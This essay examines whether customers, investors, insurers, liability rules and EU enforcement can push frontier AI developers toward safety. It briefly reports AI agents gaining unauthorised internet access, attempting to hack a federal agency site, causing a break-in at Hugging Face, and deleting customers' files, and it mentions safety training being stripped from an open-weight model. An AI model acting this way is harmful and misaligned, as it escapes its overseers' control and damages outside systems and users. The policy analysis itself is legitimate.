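Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but normally owe nothing more. If a company fails, American bankruptcy law puts secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, ahead of tort victims. The victims share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

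Suppose a developer fails with $10 billion in assets. It owes $4 billion to secured lenders, $6 billion to suppliers and $24 billion to people it has harmed. The secured lenders get all their money back. The remaining $6 billion covers a fifth of the $30 billion owed to the suppliers and victims, so the victims get $4.8 billion and lose $19.2 billion. The secured lenders had no financial reason to worry about the accident, even though they were the creditors best able to set conditions in advance.

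Companies sometimes organise themselves to limit what victims can claim. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put their dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to use independent contractors to carry crude oil. A frontier developer could try running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent company responsible. Verstein, a law professor, argues that American states compete for incorporation fees, which gives them an incentive to expand limited liability even where victims bear disproportionate losses.

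Trout looked at AI developers' finances in 2025 and was surprised to conclude that the risk of insolvency was not the main thing making them too careless, contrary to what he had previously argued. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

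Trout thinks the race for market share matters more. A start-up can fail because an accident bankrupts it or because rivals outcompete it. If its managers worry mainly about rivals, they may spend even less on preventing accidents than the company's limited assets would suggest. Trout cites studies in which companies in financial difficulty had less safe products or more workplace injuries. This pressure has probably eased for Anthropic since its share sale, but not necessarily for smaller developers.

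The largest developers could probably pay for an accident costing $20 billion, but not for the worst catastrophes. Trout estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion, more than ten times Anthropic's value when it went public.

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster on that scale. The expected harm is $16 billion a year. But its shareholders can lose only the $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year, or about 9% of the expected harm. Even a perfect court system couldn't make them bear a larger share, and 9% is well below the 16% needed for the earlier safeguard. Insurance wouldn't add much, because most reported limits for AI policies are $50 million or less.

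Taxpayers would probably cover some of the rest, through emergency services and relief for victims. If the government thought the developer was too important to lose, it might also rescue the company, as governments have rescued banks. A developer that expected such help would have even less reason to be careful.

### One company's accident can hurt its rivals

AI developers might police one another, because a disaster at one could turn customers and governments against them all. American nuclear companies did this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades each operator. Operators must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

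Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and it did protect people who had no contract with the plants. But the institute could also rely on a regulator with the power to revoke licences. The companies' shared reputation also gave them a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case abruptly ended.

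A developer acting alone counts only its own share of the industry's losses. Suppose the $100 million safeguard would also save AI companies $60 million a year in expected profits by making a public backlash less likely. A developer with a quarter of those profits would gain $15 million. With the $80 million from the top row of the table, its total benefit would be $95 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it still wouldn't add it. If all the companies decided together, they would count the whole $60 million, and the total benefit of $140 million would exceed the cost.

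AI companies have so far had no shock like Three Mile Island. Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the break-ins, so its managers have little recent experience of the public turning against the industry.

### Customers who care about strangers

Some customers may pay for other people's safety. A hospital might prefer a developer with strong biological safeguards because its doctors would have to treat the victims of an attack, and governments have similar reasons. In the last example the developer was only $5 million short, which customers who together spend $500 million a year with it could cover by paying 1% more.

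But customers would still have trouble acting together and checking how the developer spent the money. Public concern doesn't necessarily change what people buy, either. In a Quinnipiac survey cited by Hadfield and Freedman, nearly 70% of American adults said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Many of them presumably use chatbots anyway, and few decide which models their employers buy.

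Hadfield and Freedman object in principle to leaving these decisions to private companies. They argue that how much risk to accept in return for innovation is a question about values, and that the public should have a say through government. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for government-licensed verifiers of AI safety, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But a developer's customers clearly don't represent everyone it might harm, because the biggest spenders have the most influence and people who have never used AI have none.

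Customers' goodwill is also much less likely to pay for safeguards against a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve a 0.1% annual chance of a $16 trillion disaster. It would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year but save shareholders at most $750 million, so customers would have to cover at least $2.25 billion. A developer with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $35 billion a year would have to raise every customer's bill by more than 6%, mostly to protect other people.

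## Which AI developers can commercial pressure not reach?

A developer is subject to commercial pressure only if it needs something that somebody else can withhold. It may depend on outsiders for five things: paying customers, capital, rented computing power, insurance, and access to foreign markets. Governments control access to foreign markets, but a developer that loses a market also loses its customers there.

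A laboratory that sells nothing has no sales to lose, even if everyone knows it broke a safety standard, so its $\Pi$ is zero in the formula for when it pays to comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest developers for commercial pressure to reach. OpenAI needs both customers and investors because it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Anthropic has needed investors less urgently since its November share sale, but it still rents most of its computing power.

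### Developers with another source of money

Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, which brought in about $161 billion of its $165 billion revenue in 2024. Meta loses very little when a company refuses to use its AI models. Advertisers could hurt it more, but only by leaving in huge numbers. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech, yet its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier.

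Lenders have some influence over Meta, which sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 as it expanded its data centres. But if they stopped lending, Meta could keep building, but more slowly. Like Meta, Google has a huge advertising business, though it also sells AI to other companies through its cloud, so it has more corporate AI customers to lose.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Elon Musk keeps 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. The public shareholders who bought in June therefore can't outvote him. But xAI needs their money. SpaceX's AI division lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million, and accounted for 76% of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending. Starlink, the profitable satellite internet business, earned only $1.19 billion.

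At that rate, AI costs SpaceX about $10 billion a quarter. The roughly $86 billion from the June share sale would cover two years of that spending if SpaceX spent none of it on rockets, so investors can't threaten to cut xAI off soon.

Advertisers left the social network X, now part of the same AI division, after Musk bought it, and its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. X sued a group of them that year, accusing them of an illegal boycott, and some advertisers later returned. They were worried about posts rather than AI safety, but the episode suggests that Musk will accept a large commercial loss to run a company his way.

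Anthropic, a rival AI developer, is now one of SpaceX's biggest AI customers. It pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what SpaceX's AI division earned in the first quarter. Anthropic could in principle refuse to renew the deal unless xAI improved its safety practices, but computing power is scarce, and Anthropic probably needs it too badly to insist.

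### DeepSeek and its new investors

The Chinese developer DeepSeek long rejected outside money and relied on High-Flyer, founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It began accepting outside money in 2026 to pay for computing power and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about US$7.4 billion, including about 20 billion yuan from Liang.

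Most of the investors got very little power in return. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* reports that they had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes, and can't sell for five years. An investor who became worried in 2027 about DeepSeek's safety record couldn't vote against Liang or sell their stake.

China's state-backed AI investment fund got better terms, investing directly in DeepSeek and keeping its voting rights. But Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* puts its investment at only about $150 million, or 0.3% of DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation. Any influence the fund has will come mostly from the government behind it, which may want to catch up with the United States as well as to make AI safe.

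DeepSeek may become more exposed to commercial pressure as it seeks more money from investors. By July it was planning another round of up to 50 billion yuan and preparing to list in Shanghai. Company records published in November show the internet company Tencent and two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors in its latest round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. New investors can set conditions before they invest, but press accounts of these rounds don't mention any safety conditions.

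Customers have less leverage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs roughly 11 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro for input text and 35 times as much for output, so leaving DeepSeek over safety can be expensive. People who run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own computers pay the company nothing, so they have no business to withdraw. American chipmakers can't threaten to stop selling DeepSeek their best chips, because export controls already forbid those sales. V4 runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

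Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is more exposed to commercial pressure. It sells its GLM models to businesses and has had public investors since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### A laboratory without a product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build an AI system that is both safe and more capable than people. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested a product was close, but by 14 November SSI still hadn't released a model or published a paper. It had raised roughly $8 billion by then, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026).

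SSI has no customers to lose, but it depends heavily on its suppliers. It developed its systems on Google's chips, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an investor. Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026, and SSI said the deal would let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting "rare access" to the startup's secret research. An investor with that access could ask for evidence of safety as well as progress. But Nvidia's main interest is selling more chips, and the announcement doesn't show whether it asked for any safety evidence.

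SSI's independence may also make it safer. Customers and investors often want new models quickly, so a laboratory without customers has less reason to rush. But SSI publishes so little that outsiders can't tell whether it is more careful as a result.

### States and anonymous publishers

A military laboratory can get its money from a defence budget and keep its work secret from all but a few officials. It has good reason to make its systems reliable, because a weapon that does not follow orders endangers its own side. But if it decides that a risk to the public is worth taking, no customer or insurer can make it reconsider. A government can also shield a private developer from commercial pressure by replacing the business the developer loses.

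Anonymous publishers of modified open-weight models need even less from other people. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Someone who publishes such a model under a false name doesn't need investors, customers or insurance. A model hub can delete the file, but by then others may have copied it.

Buyers and investors could instead press the original developer to test what its model can do after someone removes the safeguards, and to keep the weights private if those capabilities are too dangerous. This would not help with models whose weights are already public.

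### Are the least dependent developers the least safe?

The table gives rough judgements of how much each developer depended on outsiders in late 2026, alongside its grade in the *AI Safety Index*. "Strong" means losing the resource outsiders supply would probably force the developer to change its plans within a year. "Partial" means the loss would hurt, and "weak" means the developer could carry on much as before. The judgements for Mistral, a French developer, rest partly on its position in 2025, when it raised €1.7 billion from investors and was planning its own data centre.

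| Developer | Paying customers | Outside capital | Rented computing power | Insurance | Foreign markets | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong | C+ |
| OpenAI | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | C |
| Google | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | C |
| Meta | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | D+ |
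| xAI (SpaceX) | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | F |
| DeepSeek | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | F |
| Z.ai | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | D (December 2025) |
| Mistral | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | F |
| SSI | None | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Not graded |

Insurance is a weak source of pressure on almost every developer because insurers sell so little cover for AI. Mistral is rated "partial" because business customers sometimes require smaller suppliers to have insurance.

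There is some sign that developers who depend more on outsiders get better grades. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outsiders in several ways and got relatively good grades, while xAI and DeepSeek have no strong dependency and both got an F. But Mistral, which needs customers and investors, also got an F. Google and Meta have the same entries for all five dependencies, yet Google got a C and Meta a D+. Something besides commercial pressure must explain that difference, perhaps their leaders' views.

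Even a clear pattern among eight companies wouldn't prove that commercial pressure made the leaders safer. Developers that sell to large businesses have to answer questions about safety, so they publish more, and index scores depend partly on publication. The index also leaves out the hardest cases, such as secret military laboratories and anonymous uploaders, because nobody can grade them from public documents.

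### Models that no customer has bought

Developers train and test new models before customers can buy and judge them. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from such a test. Gulf News reports that OpenAI partly suspended training after an agent got onto the internet without authorisation on 20 September. Other tools that OpenAI was testing browsed the websites of US federal agencies and tried to hack one of them.

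Customers could still punish OpenAI for these incidents by cancelling other products, but only if they find out about them, and OpenAI controls much of the information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for being slow to report a June intrusion into a public health portal. A customer who renews a contract before such a disclosure can't take the incident into account.

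Commercial pressure is therefore likely to affect whether developers release a model more than whether they train it. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected customers from an unreliable product, but it had already taken the risk of training and testing the model.

A model can also be valuable to a developer that never sells it. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a year in sales and save the developer $2 billion a year by speeding up its research. Customers who refuse to buy the model can take away only a third of its value. Sales would make up an even smaller share of that value if AI did more of the developer's research.

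### How long would pressure on the leaders help?

If buyers and insurers persuaded the leading developers to put strong safeguards on any model that can plan a serious cyberattack, the benefit would shrink once an open-weight model could plan one too, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

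How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that open models, led by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were six to seven months behind in cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached it. By then the best closed model scored 60, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 51.

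Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were new in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. If the average lags hold, open-weight models will match their general ability around March 2027 and their cyber skills around May or June. Software companies could use those months to fix many of the flaws the new models find. But a few months wouldn't be enough to prepare for every threat. Even the first widely used Covid vaccines, which arrived exceptionally fast, took about 11 months to reach the public.

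Pressure that slowed the leaders could let open-weight developers overtake them. If the leaders paused for six months while open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open-weight developers would catch up after four months and be two months ahead by the end. However, open-weight developers may need the leaders to advance quickly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If a pause halved the open-weight developers' speed, they would take eight months to catch up.

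Customers might also respond to stricter standards by moving to developers that ignore them. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic successful. If safeguards made the leading models more expensive or more likely to refuse legitimate work, some buyers would switch. The leading developers would then lose money for being careful, and more people would use models with weaker safeguards.

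### Is any developer wholly independent?

Almost every frontier developer needs advanced chips, skilled staff and users in other countries. Even SSI, which has no customers, can't train a large model without a chip supplier. So suppliers may be able to put pressure on developers that ordinary buyers can't reach.

But a developer's dependence on another party helps safety only if that party uses it for that purpose. Nvidia could ask SSI for a safety audit before delivering more computing power, but it gains when SSI grows, as both supplier and shareholder.

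Staff have shown more willingness to use their power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. They were defending their chief executive rather than a safety standard. Still, any developer, even one with no customers, would find it hard to ignore a similar threat from researchers who thought a model too dangerous to train.

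Governments can use access to their markets to put some pressure on foreign developers that buyers can't easily influence. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but Meta, which earns far more in Europe, refused to sign any of it. Foreign markets mattered in a similar way for Basel. Jones and Zeitz found that countries with no domestic bank operating abroad tended to adopt less of it.

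Those gaps in Basel adoption probably did little harm to other countries. Bhutan and Belize, for example, had taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015, but their banks are too small to cause an international crisis. An AI developer cut off from foreign customers can still endanger people abroad by releasing an open-weight model, which anyone with enough storage can download.

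## What rules would strengthen market pressure?

Few investors checked whether countries followed the Financial Stability Forum's 12 standards, so in 2000 the Forum proposed that governments and international bodies add pressure of their own. A weak financial system can harm other countries, and the Forum doubted that markets would fully account for that harm. It also thought governments would be inconsistent if they urged investors to consider the standards but ignored them in their own decisions.

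The Forum called its proposals "official incentives". The table lists the main ones, the problems the Forum expected, and a possible counterpart for AI.

| Official incentive | How it would work | Expected problem | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | The IMF and World Bank examine how well a country observes the standards | It takes many skilled staff, and countries have to volunteer | An independent audit of a developer |
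| Training | Experts help a country carry out its plan | There are too few experts | Free help with safety tests for small developers |
| Membership | An international body admits only countries that adopt its standard | Countries left out no longer feel pressure from their peers | An industry association that expels members for dropping their safety frameworks |
| Bond prospectus | A government selling bonds abroad tells investors about its assessments | It can sell the bonds somewhere less demanding | Audit results in a share prospectus |
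| Warning | Supervisors tell their banks to take care in countries with serious gaps | Other financial centres may not do the same | A regulator's warning to hospitals about a developer |
| Market access | Supervisors consider a country's compliance before admitting its banks | It can be protectionism in disguise | Limits on selling a model that breaks the rules |

Some of these rules already exist in part for AI, such as state audit laws and proposals to make audits a condition of government purchases. The prospectus idea would be easy to copy. The Forum suggested that issuers could also disclose in a prospectus when nobody had assessed the country. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to tell investors which outside audits it had passed, or that it had passed none.

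Rating agencies told the Forum that the most important official step so far had been a Basel Committee proposal under which a government could get a risk weight below 100% only if it subscribed to the IMF's standard for publishing data. At a weight of 50%, a bank lending 100 to a government would need capital of 4 instead of 8, so it could charge less interest. But by August 2000 the Committee was no longer actively considering the idea.

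That proposal would have rewarded countries for subscribing, whatever the quality of their data. In March 2000 the Financial Stability Forum had already noted that official incentives might work better for getting countries to adopt standards than for rewarding countries that complied with them. Five measures for AI have the same problem to different degrees.

### A public register of compliance

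A register would give buyers and insurers information in the form investors told the Forum they wanted. Several firms asked for "traffic lights", and one respondent suggested a regular list of the standards each country complied with. An AI register could record whether each developer had published a safety framework, passed an outside audit in the past year, and reported serious incidents on time.

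As of December 2026, nobody runs such a register. Brundage and colleagues come close to proposing one. They want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. The nearest official equivalent is the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU Code of Practice. The Commission also planned to publish the names of signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* describes publishing the names as a clear incentive to sign.

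But signing only shows that a company has promised to comply. Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice and xAI signed its safety chapter, yet both got an F in the July *AI Safety Index*. Meta refused to sign and got a D+. A buyer who relied on the Commission's list would have preferred Mistral and xAI to Meta, even though the index's experts graded them lower.

A register of compliance would be more useful, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a pass. If an audit found three serious weaknesses and the developer promised to fix them, a pass would be too generous, but a fail might be too harsh. Publishing the auditor's findings in the register, and leaving insurers to decide how much weight to give them, could partly address the Forum's objection to official scores.

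### Clearer liability

Liability gives insurers and investors a reason to care about harm to third parties. Hadfield and Freedman argue that without it, insurers can't price AI risk and an auditor's findings have no consequences. Liability reform would do the most good if it covered harm to people who aren't customers. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from customers to the developer only raises the developer's fees, but making the developer pay for harm that neither currently pays for would add a new reason to take care.

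Liability reform has mostly stalled. The EU abandoned its proposed AI liability law. Its revised product liability directive, from 2024, treats software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, but CSIS expects little change before the end of the decade. British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what a careful AI developer would do.

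Some American states are offering developers protection from lawsuits instead. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that passed a check by a licensed verifier would be presumed not liable for harms in the category checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as hiding a risk from the verifier. The bill was still in committee in August. Connecticut has passed a milder law that gives verification some weight as evidence in court, starting with a pilot in July 2027.

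The best objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for other people's crimes however careful it had been. That could discourage it from publishing open-weight models, including useful ones that pose little danger. A court could reduce the problem by considering how much the model added to what the criminal could already do, but that contribution would be hard to prove. Liability rules also cannot make a company pay more than it has.

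### Compulsory insurance and a backstop

Compulsory insurance would give every developer an insurer with a financial reason to inspect it. Trout wants the requirement to cover only catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the developers. He thinks a broad requirement with low payout limits would be worse, because it would bring in many ordinary claims while leaving each insurer with too little to lose in a catastrophe.

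CSIS proposes that the American government back private insurance, as it does for nuclear power. A July 2026 report by 37 people from insurers, AI developers and research groups suggests possible amounts. A developer's own insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-wide fund would pay the next few tens of billions.

Suppose the industry's share is $20 billion, divided equally among five developers, and one of them causes a $30 billion accident. Its insurer pays $0.5 billion, each developer pays $4 billion, and the government pays the remaining $9.5 billion. Four careful developers would each lose $4 billion because of the fifth, so they would have a strong reason to inspect it beforehand. But in a $16 trillion disaster, the insurer and the industry together would cover only about 0.1% of the loss.

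No country appears to have adopted such a scheme for frontier AI. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better data on losses before using it. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing, since nobody would need it.

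A developer that expects the government to cover losses above $20.5 billion has less reason to prevent them, even if the government never pays. The 2026 report itself warns that America's terrorism insurance programme works as a subsidy and may have made policyholders less careful. Charging developers for the government's promise would help, but the government would know no better than insurers how much to charge.

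The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

### The incident database

CSIS considers a shared record of AI incidents the cheapest of its proposals and wants it first, because insurers can't estimate losses without data. Companies could report routine incidents voluntarily to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, but they would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

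The voluntary part copies a system that NASA has run for America's aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. NASA removes their names, and people who report get limited protection from punishment. The idea has unusually broad support. The July report supports it, and Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want regulators to require standard data on incidents.

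NIST doesn't appear to have started building the database. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress includes federal reporting.

Anonymous reports would help an insurer estimate how often coding agents delete customers' files, but wouldn't show which developer's agents do it most. The insurer could use them to set more accurate premiums for the industry as a whole, but not to charge careful developers less. CSIS also wants the law to keep mandatory reports out of lawsuits, which would encourage honesty but deny victims some of the best evidence. Anonymity and legal protection suit a database meant for learning from accidents better than one meant for market discipline. Publishing the developer's name for severe incidents, while keeping routine reports anonymous, might be a reasonable compromise.

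CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than security flaws, because attackers learn little from hearing that a model invented a medical code. This is true of ordinary errors, but a detailed account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon could help the next person do it. The database would therefore need a restricted section for the most serious incidents.

### Market access in the EU

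Unlike customers, the EU can take a model off the market. Its AI Act gave the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

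It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $35 billion, the maximum would be about $1.05 billion. In the earlier example, the developer expected to lose $50 million in business if it didn't comply, while compliance cost $200 million. If it had Anthropic's revenue and faced the maximum fine, the same 25% chance of being caught would add about $260 million to its expected loss, so complying would cost less than not complying.

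The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, some of the requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks.

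Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. Campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model by early December.

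Hadfield and Freedman suggest a version for countries that can't run their own evaluations. Such a country could admit any model approved by a licensed verifier in a trusted partner country. This would save small countries a lot of work, but a model approved by one weak verifier could then enter all of their markets.

One of the Forum's worries about market access applies to both versions. Threatening to deny access has little effect on a country or developer that doesn't want it. An open-weight model also remains on people's computers after its developer withdraws it, and a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory may never reach the EU market.

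### Did refusing to sign the Code cost anything?

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that signing brings legal certainty that other companies don't get. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that, when the EU confirmed the Code, signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

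About 26 companies signed the Code at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Euronews, 2025). Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", TechInformed reports, and no Chinese company was on the first list.

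No published evidence shows that customers or investors penalised Meta for refusing. Meta's case is a poor test of market pressure, though, because the company depends so little on customers who pay for its AI. Customers could also infer little about safety from the refusal, since Meta still had to obey the Act. If refusing does harm Meta, the harm is more likely to come from closer scrutiny by the Commission, which could not begin enforcing the rules until August 2026.

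### How these rules could go wrong

Each measure gives developers a reason to look compliant, which is often cheaper than complying. Trout notes that some insurers have encouraged customers to do box-checking exercises to avoid liability. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could also become box-checking exercises. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. It would have the power to hold bad auditors to account, for example by withdrawing their accreditation.

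Connecticut and Ohio would license verifiers for similar reasons. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would still choose and pay the verifiers, as bond issuers chose and paid rating agencies before the financial crisis. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas states would supervise verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea.

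Licensing verifiers would help only if the state checked their work and revoked some licences. American regulators began officially recognising the main rating agencies in 1975, and that recognition made their ratings more valuable without making them more accurate.

The largest companies may also shape the standards. Independent experts drew up the EU Code, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, recommended it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", as quoted by IAPP. Big developers know most about the technology, so excluding them would produce worse rules. But they would also benefit from tests that their own models already pass, much as the biggest banks stood to gain from Basel II.

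Small developers could struggle with the cost of audits and fines. A basic $300,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $3 million a year, while even a $600,000 audit would take about 0.002% of Anthropic's. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 million up to €15 million, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The draft bill in Congress avoids much of this problem by requiring outside verification only for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory like SSI, which has no product to sell.

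A certificate can also make people less careful. A bank may skip its own tests for payment errors because a model has passed an official check, even if that check covered only biological weapons. The expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits would at least stop a buyer from relying on a certificate for a model that has since changed.

### Is this just regulation under another name?

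Companies can reasonably complain that a standard isn't voluntary if refusing it brings tougher inspections. Bertuzzi reports that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Critics could make the same complaint about compulsory insurance, because the state forbids a company to operate unless it meets an insurer's requirements. Voters also can't remove an insurer for setting bad rules, as they could a government.

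Hadfield and Freedman argue that private enforcement has always needed public rules. American stockbrokers have a private regulator, but a government agency supervises it. Private bodies write fire codes, which have legal force because governments adopt them. Railway companies agreed on time zones and track widths among themselves, but each gained by matching the others. An AI developer can gain by skipping a costly safeguard while its rivals pay for theirs, so agreement alone is less likely to hold.

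Hadfield and Freedman also warn that industry self-regulation can weaken support for binding laws by making it look as though someone is already in charge. It is therefore important to be clear about which measures depend on markets. If customers and insurers stopped caring about safety, the Commission could still fine a developer or withdraw its model, but a register would achieve almost nothing because nobody would act on the information in it.
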